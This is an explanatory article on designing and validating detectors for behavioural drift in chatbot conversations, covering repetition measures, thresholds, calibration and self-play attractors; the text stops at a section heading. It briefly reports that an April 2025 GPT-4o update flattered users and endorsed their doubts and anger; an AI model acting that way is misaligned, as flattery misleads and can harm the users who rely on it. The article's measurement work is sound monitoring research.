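# Designing and validating anomaly detectors for behavioural drift in chatbot conversations

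## What drift in a conversation is and what a detector does

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Over a long conversation, a chatbot may begin to repeat itself, keep returning to one topic, or lose the style and role it started with. Drift is a change of this sort within one conversation, while the model itself stays the same. An anomaly detector is a separate program that turns each reply into numbers and raises an alarm when those numbers depart from a baseline, meaning the conversations or early turns that define normal behaviour. Detectors are useful because a company that serves millions of conversations cannot have people read them all.

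### How earlier replies shape later ones

A language model usually keeps no memory of a chat between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot's software assembles one long text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The context begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and which the user normally does not see. The rest consists of all the user's messages and the chatbot's replies so far, in order, ending with the newest message. The model generates an answer piece by piece, choosing each piece with some randomness, and the software adds the answer to the context for the next turn. (A turn is usually one user message and the reply to it, though some studies count every message as a turn.) After twenty turns, the system prompt may be a few lines at the top of many pages, a good part of which the model wrote.

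Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of what this does to behaviour in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of one model, either LLaMA2-chat-70B or gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt. They then went back to every round and replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed question. For instance, they asked a chatbot instructed to reply in French what it does in London as a tourist, and a few lines of code computed the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow the other speaker's. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same tasks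 either with all the information at once or piece by piece over several turns. Scores were 39% lower on average across six kinds of task when the information came piece by piece. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their score, so the rewording did not explain the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details early and then build on those guesses.

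In both experiments the other speaker's messages accumulate along with the model's own, so neither isolates the effect of the model's own words. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of that effect. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code into the new code, which introduced a bug. The new code was correct when the earlier answer was left out of the context.

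Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the same thing on a large scale. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score of the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577. To check whether the shorter context explained the gain, they also repeated the word to match the length of the original reply in 264 conversations. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so the content of the earlier replies mattered and not only their length. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions but fell by 0.133 on writing code, where the earlier replies were evidently useful.

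Newer models still lose performance when information arrives in pieces. In the same experiments, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. The loss also depends partly on training, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) presents a method that recovers 75 to 100% of it. Both results are reasons not to reuse one model's baseline for another.

### Drift, version change and change of input

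A chatbot can also behave differently because its provider has changed the model. GPT-4 told prime from composite numbers with 84% accuracy in March 2023 but 51% in June, though its name had not changed (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Such a version change affects new conversations from the first reply, whereas drift builds up during a conversation and is normally absent from a new one.

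That difference gives a simple way to tell them apart. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for version changes without holding a conversation, by sending the same short prompts at two dates and comparing the first word or word-piece of the answers. These checks are useful because providers often change models without notice, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that outsiders do little to monitor whether a fixed version name still refers to the same model. After a model change, a drift detector's old baseline describes a system that no longer exists. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that this can cause spurious alarms or, worse, a false sense of coverage. It recommends suspending the monitored system, discarding the baseline and building a new one.

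The users may also have changed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use, so a baseline from the earlier period would fit the later one badly. Users' requests also change within a chat. A user who has finished a tax return and asks for a bedtime story should get replies with a different vocabulary and tone. Many detectors cannot distinguish such changes from a fault. *What Changed?* (2026) tested standard change detectors on artificial data streams, with thresholds set to give no false alarms on unchanging data. Those that track a model's errors still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed.

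Drift can be hard to separate from a change of input, because some subjects cause drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models through simulated conversations. The activity stayed close to its usual assistant pattern during coding and writing, but moved far from it during therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. A detector with a baseline of coding chats would raise many alarms on therapy chats, some for real drift and some only because people talk about grief differently than about code. One way to separate the two is to ask a fixed question at every turn, as Li, Liu and colleagues did. Another is to compare the conversation with a matched control, which has similar length and structure but lacks the content suspected of causing drift.

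### Three kinds of change, and why odd is not the same as bad

Repetition is the most obvious kind of drift. Suppose a user plans a garden with a chatbot and asks about soil, then pests, then watering. By the twentieth turn, every reply opens with "A good garden rewards patience" and ends with the same offer to draw up a calendar.

An attractor is a topic, style or pattern into which conversations settle from many different starting points. For example, three chats might begin with bicycle repair, chess and bread, but by turn 30 the chatbot is talking about lighthouses in all of them. One such chat would not prove that lighthouses are an attractor, because the user may like lighthouses, so showing an attractor requires chats with many different starting points.

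Drift in style or role is a departure from an instruction or from how the chatbot behaved early in the conversation. For example, a museum's chatbot told to play a gruff ship's captain who answers in two sentences might be writing cheerful paragraphs with bullet points by turn 25.

None of these replies is necessarily wrong. The captain's bullet points may be more useful than his growling, and a chatbot that gives the same answer when asked the same question twice is working as intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real example of drift, though between model versions. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the company notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. Conversely, a fluent, polite but false answer may be very close to the baseline, which matters more for safety. A drift detector measures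 distance from normal behaviour, and someone still has to judge whether that distance matters.

### From reply to alarm

The detector first measures a reply. The measurement may be a simple statistic, such as the share of the reply's phrases that occurred in earlier replies. It may be an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Or it may be a rating from an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's replies.

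Next the detector compares the measurement with the baseline, which gives the drift score: a number for each turn that expresses how far behaviour is from normal. *SPASM* (2026), which simulates people with assigned personalities, puts the same questions to the model at different points of a conversation and computes

drift at turn *t* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* is the embedding of the answer at turn *t* and *b* that of the baseline answer. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. If *b* were (1, 0) and *a* were (0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift score 0.2; real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

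In the last step, the detector compares the drift score with a threshold. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) defines the alarm time as the first turn *t* at which a statistic *W*ₜ exceeds a fixed value *b*. The statistic may be the latest score alone, or it may combine all the scores so far. If it combines them, a small but persistent departure can set off the alarm even though no single reply looks strange.

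*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift detector for a model playing a student with ADHD in 28-message conversations. After every four messages, four LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6) rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, giving a total between 0 and 54. The drift score was the absolute difference between a later total and the first, which served as the baseline. The threshold was the spread of first totals among conversations without any intervention, about 4.3 points. When the drift score crossed this threshold, the detector triggered a reminder of the role.

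Without intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, a drift so large that almost any threshold would have caught it. It is harder to say how often the detector would have raised an alarm in a steady conversation, because the threshold reflects how much conversations differ from one another at the start, not how much one steady conversation varies from one rating to the next.

A long conversation may distract an LLM judge in the same ways it distracts the chatbot. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge and ran a second version in which it saw only the user's earlier messages. Leins and colleagues showed their judges only the part of the conversation under review and withheld the student's instructions.

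The baseline can also come from outside the conversation. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same history. The distance fluctuated around a stable level, whereas the ADHD scores were still falling when the conversations ended. The two studies measured different things over different lengths, so they do not contradict each other, but a designer has to allow for both patterns. Once drift has levelled off, a detector that compares each reply only with the few before it will give low scores, while one that keeps the opening as its baseline will continue to give high scores.

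### Twenty invented conversations

Suppose a builder runs a detector with a threshold of 0.50 on ten stationary conversations, which have no scheduled change, and ten in which a change begins at a known turn. Each row of the table shows one conversation of each kind, and both kinds are ordered by each conversation's highest drift score.

| Stationary: highest score | Alarm | Drifted: highest score | Change begins at turn | Alarm at turn |
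|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | no | 0.30 | 18 | none |
| 0.18 | no | 0.44 | 13 | none |
| 0.21 | no | 0.55 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.58 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.28 | no | 0.64 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.33 | no | 0.69 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.36 | no | 0.73 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.41 | no | 0.78 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.47 | no | 0.85 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.62 | yes | 0.91 | 11 | 13 |

The detector raised an alarm in one of the ten stationary conversations, so its false-alarm rate, the share of conversations without drift in which it raises an alarm, is 1 in 10. It missed the drift in two of the ten drifted conversations, which never reached 0.50. In the other eight, the detection delay, the number of turns between the start of the change and the alarm, ranged from 2 to 10 and averaged 5. This average excludes the two misses, so a detector that catches only obvious drift can appear fast.

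Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 0.40 the detector would miss one drifted conversation and raise three false alarms; at 0.65 it would raise none and miss five. The AUC sums up the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen drifted case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs, and the drifted conversation has the higher score in 91 of them, so the AUC is 0.91. It says nothing about delay, and a user of the detector must still pick a threshold. (*SPASM* uses the same three letters for the area under a curve of drift over time, where lower is better.)

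### Design data, calibration set, held-out test set

A threshold of 0.50 makes three mistakes on these twenty conversations, and no other threshold makes fewer. If the builder found 0.50 by trying every value on the same twenty, the three mistakes show how well the threshold fits those conversations, and it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

Builders can avoid this by dividing their conversations into a design set, a calibration set and a held-out test set. They use the design set to try out measurements, study failures and change the detector as often as they like. They use the calibration set only to set the threshold. For example, a builder who will accept false alarms in 5% of conversations might take 200 fresh stationary ones, record the highest drift score in each, and set the threshold so that ten of those scores lie above it. After that, neither the detector nor the threshold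 may change. The builder then measures the error rates to report on the test set, which contains only conversations that were not used to design, tune or calibrate the detector. Each conversation has to stay whole within one set, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other and would leak information between sets.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) kept the jobs separate in this way, setting thresholds on 2,000 artificial sequences without a real change and checking them on 2,000 others. It also applied detection rules developed on conversations with GPT-4o-mini, unchanged, to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The rules failed on both models. On Llama, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 drifted conversations but also in 6 of 12 stationary ones. Testing only on GPT-4o-mini conversations would have missed this failure, so the held-out conversations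 have to come from every model on which the detector will run.

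## Measuring repetition in the text

Repetition is the easiest kind of drift to measure, because a short program can count repeated words without interpreting them. Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "water the roses" contains two 2-grams, "water the" and "the roses".

### Loops inside a reply

The basic measure is the share of n-grams in a stretch of text that repeat an earlier one:

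Seq-Rep-*n* = 1 − (number of different *n*-grams) / (number of all *n*-grams).

Suppose a user asks how to care for roses and the chatbot gets stuck: "You can water the roses and then you can water the roses and then you can". These 16 words contain 13 4-grams. The first seven are new and the last six are copies, so Seq-Rep-4 is 1 − 7/13 = 0.46. A healthy reply of the same length might be "Water the roses in the morning, because wet leaves at night give the roses black spot". It mentions the roses twice, but no run of four words repeats, so its Seq-Rep-4 is 1 − 13/13 = 0.

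With single words instead of 4-grams, the stuck reply would score 0.56 and the healthy one, which uses "the" three times and "roses" twice, would score 0.19. A reply has to repeat some words to stay on its subject, so a small *n* partly measures whether the chatbot keeps to the topic. A large *n* makes the measure fragile, since changing one word breaks up to *n* n-grams. Four is a common compromise. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines three lengths into 1 − *D*₂ × *D*₃ × *D*₄, where *D*ₙ is the number of different *n*-grams divided by the total number. The stuck reply scores 0.87 on this measure and the healthy one 0.07.

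Seq-Rep does not distinguish one phrase repeated many times from many phrases repeated once. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, therefore measure how much of a text its dominant phrase accounts for:

coverage = *n* × (occurrences of the phrase) / (length of the text).

The stuck reply contains the same seven-word phrase twice in full, so the phrase covers 14 of the 16 words, or 0.88. A phrase has to occur at least twice to count, since otherwise every text would have full coverage. Lee and colleagues try phrases of 4 to 16 word-pieces and call a text degenerate if coverage reaches 30%. By this rule, 5.9% of a Llama model's continuations of Wikipedia passages were degenerate when it chose words with the usual randomness, and 26.6% were degenerate when it always chose the most probable next word. A baseline therefore has to come from a chatbot with the same randomness setting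 as the one being monitored.

A longer text also offers more chances for a phrase to recur, so its Seq-Rep tends to be higher even if the style is the same. For replies of varying length, Lee and colleagues divide the number of different words by the number expected if every word were drawn at random from a vocabulary of *V* words. For a text of *C* words, the expected number is *V*(1 − (1 − 1/*V*)^*C*). With a vocabulary of 30,000, this is about 984 for a text of 1,000 words, so at the length of a normal reply the result is almost the same as dividing by the total number of words. Cutting every text into windows of equal length is simpler and works better.

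### A threshold for speech models

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, used such windows on models that listen and speak at the same time. They played 40 recordings of people in conversation, each for up to an hour, to models such as Moshi and PersonaPlex and scored the text the models produced alongside their speech. Each window held 32 words and began 16 words after the start of the previous one. A window counted as repetitive if its Seq-Rep-4 was at least 0.30, which means that at least nine of its 29 4-grams were copies. Two repetitive windows in a row counted as a loop. They found loops in 26 of Moshi's 40 conversations, starting after about 20 minutes on average, and in 36 of PersonaPlex's, starting after about 10 minutes on average.

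Kim and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.30 by looking at real output. In the examples below 0.30, a phrase occurred at most twice in a window, which happens in ordinary talk, while at 0.30 the same phrase occurred three times. These examples came from the same PersonaPlex conversations that the threshold was then used to judge, so it needed checking against other settings. On the 20 longest recordings, the researchers also tried thresholds of 0.20 and 0.40, windows half as long and twice as long, and a rule that needed only one repetitive window. Depending on the settings, between 9 and 20 of the 20 conversations of each original model contained a loop. For versions with two repairs against collapse, the number was 0 under the two-window rule and at most 3 under the one-window rule. The conclusion that the repairs work therefore holds under all these settings, but the share of conversations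 that loop depends heavily on them.

The zero for the repaired models is not a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. One of the repairs penalises the reuse of recent words, so these conversations probably contain less repetition than normal ones. A fairer test would use stationary conversations from a model without such a penalty.

Kim and colleagues also transcribed the audio with two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper and applied the same rule to the transcripts. Nearly every conversation with a loop in the model's own text also had one in the transcript (precision 1.00 and 0.98). But only about 70% of the conversations with loops in the transcript, which included all 40 from each original model, also had them in the model's text. The true number of looping conversations may lie between the two counts, because a recogniser can add loops when speech is unclear, and all 80 conversations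 from the original models eventually turned into gibberish. Eight listeners tested the study's labels for gibberish, but the transcript comparison uses the same rule on both texts, so it does not establish whether people would call the flagged speech repetitive.

A window of 32 words suits speech models, whose loops are short. If a model keeps repeating the same *p* different words, a full window scores 1 − *p*/29, which is 0.31 for a loop of 20 words but 0.28 for one of 21. A text chatbot that repeated a 40-word paragraph verbatim would score 0. Windows of 64 words would catch loops of up to 42 words but raise the alarm later. Even with 32-word windows, the two-window rule needs 48 words of text before it can raise an alarm.

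Thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. Eshra and colleagues gave several models the same kind of prompts, made of nearly random word-pieces. The top tenth of replies scored at least 0.208 on their combined measure for Qwen3-14B and at least 0.865 for GPT-OSS-20B. Such prompts are nothing like normal chats, and many of the high scores were real loops, but a threshold between these two values would behave very differently on the two models.

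An early alarm is useful because repetition makes further repetition more likely. Kim and colleagues forced the word "purple" into the models' speech up to 32 times and then let them continue freely for 20 seconds. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28.4% of PersonaPlex's words, but less than 10% of Moshi's. Loops can also be easy to break at the start. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the first two word-pieces of a loop with other likely ones and let the model continue, the share of degenerate texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. However, the first repeat looks the same whether or not a loop follows, so they had to find the start of the loop afterwards, and some detection delay is unavoidable.

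Some detectors instead look for improbable text using perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. This fails for loops because they are very predictable. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a friendly greeting had a perplexity of 68.9 under the older model GPT-2, while gibberish full of the repeated word "a" had 4.5. A detector that flagged text with high perplexity would have flagged the greeting.

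### Repetition across turns

A chatbot that ends every reply with the same offer may never repeat itself within a reply. To catch this, a detector has to compare each reply with the earlier ones. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, do so in two ways. One is the share of the current turn's different 4-grams that occurred in any earlier turn:

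cross-turn repetition = (different 4-grams of turn *t* found in turns 1 to *t* − 1) / (different 4-grams of turn *t*).

The other measure, the sentence reuse rate, is the share of the current turn's sentences whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one sentence from an earlier turn. "Shall I draw up a calendar for you?" and "Would you like me to make you a calendar?" share no 4-gram, but their embeddings may well be similar enough to count as reuse.

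Both measures rise as the conversation gets longer, even if the chatbot's behaviour stays the same, because each new sentence has more earlier ones to resemble. Suppose that every reply has ten sentences and that any two sentences have a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.8 for similarity by coincidence. In the second reply, each sentence has ten earlier sentences to match, so its chance of counting as reused is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. In the thirtieth reply, each sentence has 290, and the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁰, or about 25%. A detector with a fixed threshold of 20% would eventually raise an alarm in almost every long conversation.

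Herbster and colleagues dealt with this by comparing conversations at the same turn. They tested whether steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, makes the model repetitive. In their self-play conversations, one copy of a model played the user and another played the assistant, with or without steering. Repetition rose even without steering, so only the difference between steered and unsteered conversations could show an effect. The crudest method, which steers every word equally, produced the most repetition. The gentlest method produced about as much as no steering when the aim was honesty. Repetition within single replies, which does not depend on the length of the history, supports the finding for the crude method. With that method, it rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 by the ninth turn in conversations with a distressed user.

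In real use, a chat has no unsteered version to compare it with. The builder can instead record how high the score normally is at each turn in the calibration set's stationary conversations, and set a separate threshold for each turn. Another option is to compare each reply with only the previous five, for example, which keeps the number of comparisons constant from the sixth turn on but misses a story that the chatbot repeats after 20 turns. Neither method fully corrects for changes in reply length, so the baseline should contain replies of similar length.

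### The same moves in different words

A chatbot can also repeat the same conversational moves in different words. For example, it may answer every worry with sympathy, then a fact, then advice. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 322 emotional-support conversations between users and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and in 50 between people. The researchers trained a program to label each sentence with any of ten moves, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. For each move, they calculated the probability that it occurs in a reply if it occurred in the previous one. The average was 0.27 for people and 0.50 to 0.56 for the models.

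BERTScore, a common measure that uses word embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, hardly separated people from the models. Consecutive replies scored 0.865 for people and 0.858 to 0.860 for the models, so by this measure people were slightly more repetitive. Replies in a supportive conversation are all similar in meaning, which leaves little room for the score to vary. The overlap in 2-grams between consecutive replies was 0.022 for people and 0.089 to 0.119 for the models, at least four times as high. Zhan and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe the repetition as invisible to standard similarity measures.

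The gap in moves may partly reflect reply length. People's replies averaged about 21 words and two moves. The study does not give these averages for the three older models, but two small Qwen3 models it also tested averaged 70 to 75 words and about 4.5 moves. If each reply used two of the ten moves at random, a move would have a 0.20 chance of recurring in the next reply. With 4.5 moves, the chance would be 0.45. Reply length could therefore explain much of the difference between 0.27 and 0.50.

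Zhan and colleagues partly answer this objection by also calculating how often a move occurs when it was absent from the previous reply. For people, the move was about as likely whether or not the previous reply contained it, but for the models the difference was large. This difference is the better measure for a detector, because a chatbot that simply writes long replies with many moves would have high rates in both cases.

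A detector therefore has to label what sentences do to catch this kind of repetition, and some labels will be wrong. The labelling program reached an average F1 score of 0.80 (a combined measure of missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect) on a test set of sentences written only by people, but most of the replies it later labelled came from models. A builder should first check the labels on the chatbot's own replies. The scheme of ten moves is also designed for emotional support, so a coding assistant would need a different one.

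Users whose chatbot repeated its moves more were somewhat less willing to talk to it again, with a correlation of −0.29. The repetition may have put them off, but a difficult conversation could also have caused both the repetition and the reluctance.

### Compression as a cheap measure

Compression programs shorten files by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a repetitive file shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed size. Computing it takes only a few lines of code and doesn't require embeddings or a choice of *n*-gram length.

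A reader of an online catalogue of model attractors used the program Brotli to compress the catalogue's recorded conversations, most of which show a model talking to itself. The table gives some of the compression ratios.

| Recorded conversations | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large with itself | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with itself | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with itself (two files) | 15.5 and 12.5 |
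| GPT-5.2 with itself (two files) | 11.8 and 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with itself | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 8B with itself | 1.2 |

Trinity Large and the Olmo models had high ratios, and people who read the conversations found that these models fell into word-for-word repetition much more often than the others. The ratio worked as a quick way to choose which files to read first.

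The rest of the table is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 has a ratio of about 11 with itself but less than 4 with a different model. It may repeat itself three times as much when talking to itself, but the file format could also explain the difference. Such files contain labels and settings that recur with every message, and if a file stores each message twice, once from each speaker's side, its ratio roughly doubles even if the conversation has no repetition. The ratio of 1.2 for Llama 3.3 8B is too low for normal English text of any substantial length and probably comes from a nearly empty file.

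Length distorts the ratio too. A conversation that repeats one paragraph 40 times has almost twice the ratio of one that repeats it 20 times, though both are equally stuck. Four files named after the same training stage of an Olmo model had ratios from 17 to 54. Either the settings or chance caused this threefold difference, so a single file is weak evidence about a model.

Most of these problems disappear if the builder extracts only the chatbot's words and compresses the same number of words from each conversation. For an alarm at each turn, a better quantity is how much the new reply adds to the compressed history:

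novelty = (compressed size of history and reply − compressed size of history) / (compressed size of reply).

This measure is close to 1 when a reply uses new wording and close to 0 when it exactly copies an earlier one. It still falls gradually as the history grows, so, like sentence reuse, it needs a baseline for each turn. It cannot detect an idea repeated in new words.

### When repetition is correct

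Suppose a user asks for a watering timetable and the chatbot answers "Monday: water the roses for ten minutes. Tuesday: water the roses for ten minutes", and so on until Sunday. In the first 32-word window, nine of the 29 4-grams repeat earlier ones, which gives a Seq-Rep-4 of 0.31. The next window, which starts 16 words later, has ten repeats and scores 0.34. Both scores are above 0.30, so the rule for speech models would flag a correct and useful answer.

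Code has the same problem, because programs repeat the same commands with small changes. So do tables, forms, and song lyrics with a refrain. Measures across turns have a similar problem, because a user who asks for a recipe again should get the same recipe, and a user who is correcting a contract clause by clause should get most of each clause back unchanged.

The detector can remove code, tables and lists before it scores the rest of the reply, or score them against a separate baseline of such content. Removal is simpler, but it would hide a loop inside a list, such as a shopping list that repeats the same three items 50 times. To handle text that the user supplied, the detector can leave out all n-grams that occur in the user's messages.

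Requests for repetition need a different check because the repetition is what the user wants. When the detector raises an alarm, it can send the user's latest request, with any text it refers to, to the same model in a new conversation. If the new answer is just as repetitive, as it would be for the timetable, the request explains the repetition and the detector can cancel the alarm. If the new answer is varied, the earlier conversation probably caused the repetition. This check requires one extra reply per alarm, or a few if the builder wants to average out random variation between replies.

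A builder also has to include such requests when measuring false alarms. The speech models made small talk and the supportive chatbots discussed feelings, so neither study shows how often a timetable or a page of code would set off an alarm. The stationary conversations in the calibration set should contain code, lists and repeated questions about as often as real conversations do. If they contain only small talk, the threshold will be too low, and most false alarms will come from conversations where users asked for the repetitive text.

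## Topic attractors when models talk to each other

A chatbot can keep returning to one subject in different words, which measures of repeated phrases will miss. Researchers usually look for these topic attractors in self-play, where two copies of a model talk to each other without a person steering them.

### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Two copies of the model held 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each. In one conversation shown in the card, they begin by asking each other what it is like to be an AI. Near the end, they exchange one-word lines about gratitude and unity between rows of spiral emojis. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the usual course as philosophical exploration, then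 mutual gratitude, then symbols with hardly any words, and reports that more than 90% of the conversations follow it. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this and had also seen it in other Claude models.

The card's emoji counts show why a detector should not rely on averages. The spiral emoji appeared in 16.5% of the conversations and averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the about 3,000 total uses.

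The attractor also appeared in automated safety tests, where an auditor gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate.

### How a small bias could grow

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that self-play amplifies a bias too small to notice in a single reply. He compares this to what happened when people asked ChatGPT to reproduce a photograph repeatedly. Each copy differed slightly from the last, and after hundreds of copies everyone in the picture had become a caricature of a black person. Alexander suspects that ChatGPT has a slight bias towards adding diversity, which accumulated from copy to copy. He offers a similar explanation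 for Claude, which he calls "just a theory". In his view, training Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious gave it the character of a mild hippie, and two such speakers with no task would encourage each other until they talked only about hippie topics.

A simple equation shows why the lack of a task matters. Let *x*ₜ be the share of message *t* that concerns bliss, *b* a small push that each message adds, and *k* the strength with which a task pulls the conversation back:

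*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *x*ₜ + *b*.

With *b* = 0.01 and no task (*k* = 0), the share reaches 0.60 after 60 messages. With *k* = 0.2, it levels off at *b*/*k* = 0.05, which few readers would notice.

Several experiments could test the explanation. If it is right, a model that brings up consciousness slightly more often in single replies should reach the attractor sooner, so researchers could measure this bias first and predict the outcome. Changing the bias with a system prompt should change where the conversation ends. Replacing one speaker's messages with prewritten neutral ones should slow the growth, since only the other speaker would add to the bias.

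One result suggests that models' leanings do not always grow stronger as they talk. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model discuss controversial proposals without assigned sides, and after each turn asked the speakers how much they agreed with statements about the proposal. The models settled at different levels of support, with Grok 4.1 more in favour and Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat against, but they did not become steadily more extreme.

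### Where different models end up

In their main experiment, Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in several models. Two copies of a model debated 20 subjects, such as zoos, school uniforms and free college, for 20 turns each. One copy received reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. Different models also debated each other, in 17 pairings.

The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. Replies about zoos resemble each other whichever model wrote them, so they subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic:

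*x* = *e* − (average of *e* over all replies on the topic).

The result describes how a reply differs from others on its topic, for instance in style or stance. Ko and Geiping drew maps using the first two principal components (the directions along which the data vary most), which they fitted on the self-play replies alone. On these maps, the debates start close together and then move apart, each model towards its own region.

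To measure how separate the regions are, they took each model's final replies, one point per topic with the two roles averaged, and computed

*S*(A) = *d*²(A, B) / *W*(A).

Here *W*(A) is the spread of model A, the average squared distance of its points from their centre. *d*²(A, B) is the average squared distance between a point of A and a point of B, where B is the other model for which this is smallest. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as a sign that A's region is separate. All eight models scored above 1, ranging from 1.50 to 4.08.

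However, this score can never be below 1, because it equals 1 plus the ratio of the average squared distance of B's points from A's centre to A's spread. For example, suppose that A has two points on a line, at −1 and 1, so its spread is 1. If both of B's points are at 0, the score is 1. If they are also at −1 and 1, the score is 2, even though the two models are identical. A score below 2 therefore means that B's final replies are closer to A's centre, on average, than A's own replies are. Four of the eight models have such a score.

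| Model | Spread of final replies | Separation score | Spread at last turn ÷ spread at first | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 0.07 | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.30 | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 0.57 | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.38 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
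| Grok 4.1 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 0.37 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

An attractor in the strict sense would also draw conversations on different topics together. The fourth column shows that this happened for only three models. For the other five, final replies varied more between topics than first replies did. Final replies still cluster by model on the two-dimensional map, though only slightly better than chance, and they do not cluster by topic. But most models' final replies are spread over a broad region, so the term "attractor" fits them only loosely.

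Ko and Geiping also checked whether the debate format had produced the regions. The models still moved apart on the map when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds, and the broad pattern held with a different embedding program. These checks make it unlikely that the roles or chance explain the differences between models, though the evidence for roles and seeds is only a plot, without an error rate.

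In debates between different models, each tended to move towards the place where its partner ends up in self-play. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the final replies of the two models in self-play on a topic, and *m* the final reply of A when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / ‖*s*_B − *s*_A‖².

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Models that debated Claude Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does in self-play.

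Part of the pull would appear even if neither model influenced the other. If *s*_A is an unusual reply, almost any other reply by the same model lies closer to the centre, and often closer to B as well. Computing α with a second self-play run in place of the mixed debate would measure this effect. The effect cannot explain the whole ranking, because Claude Haiku has the smallest pull despite a fairly wide spread.

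### Six phases in newer models

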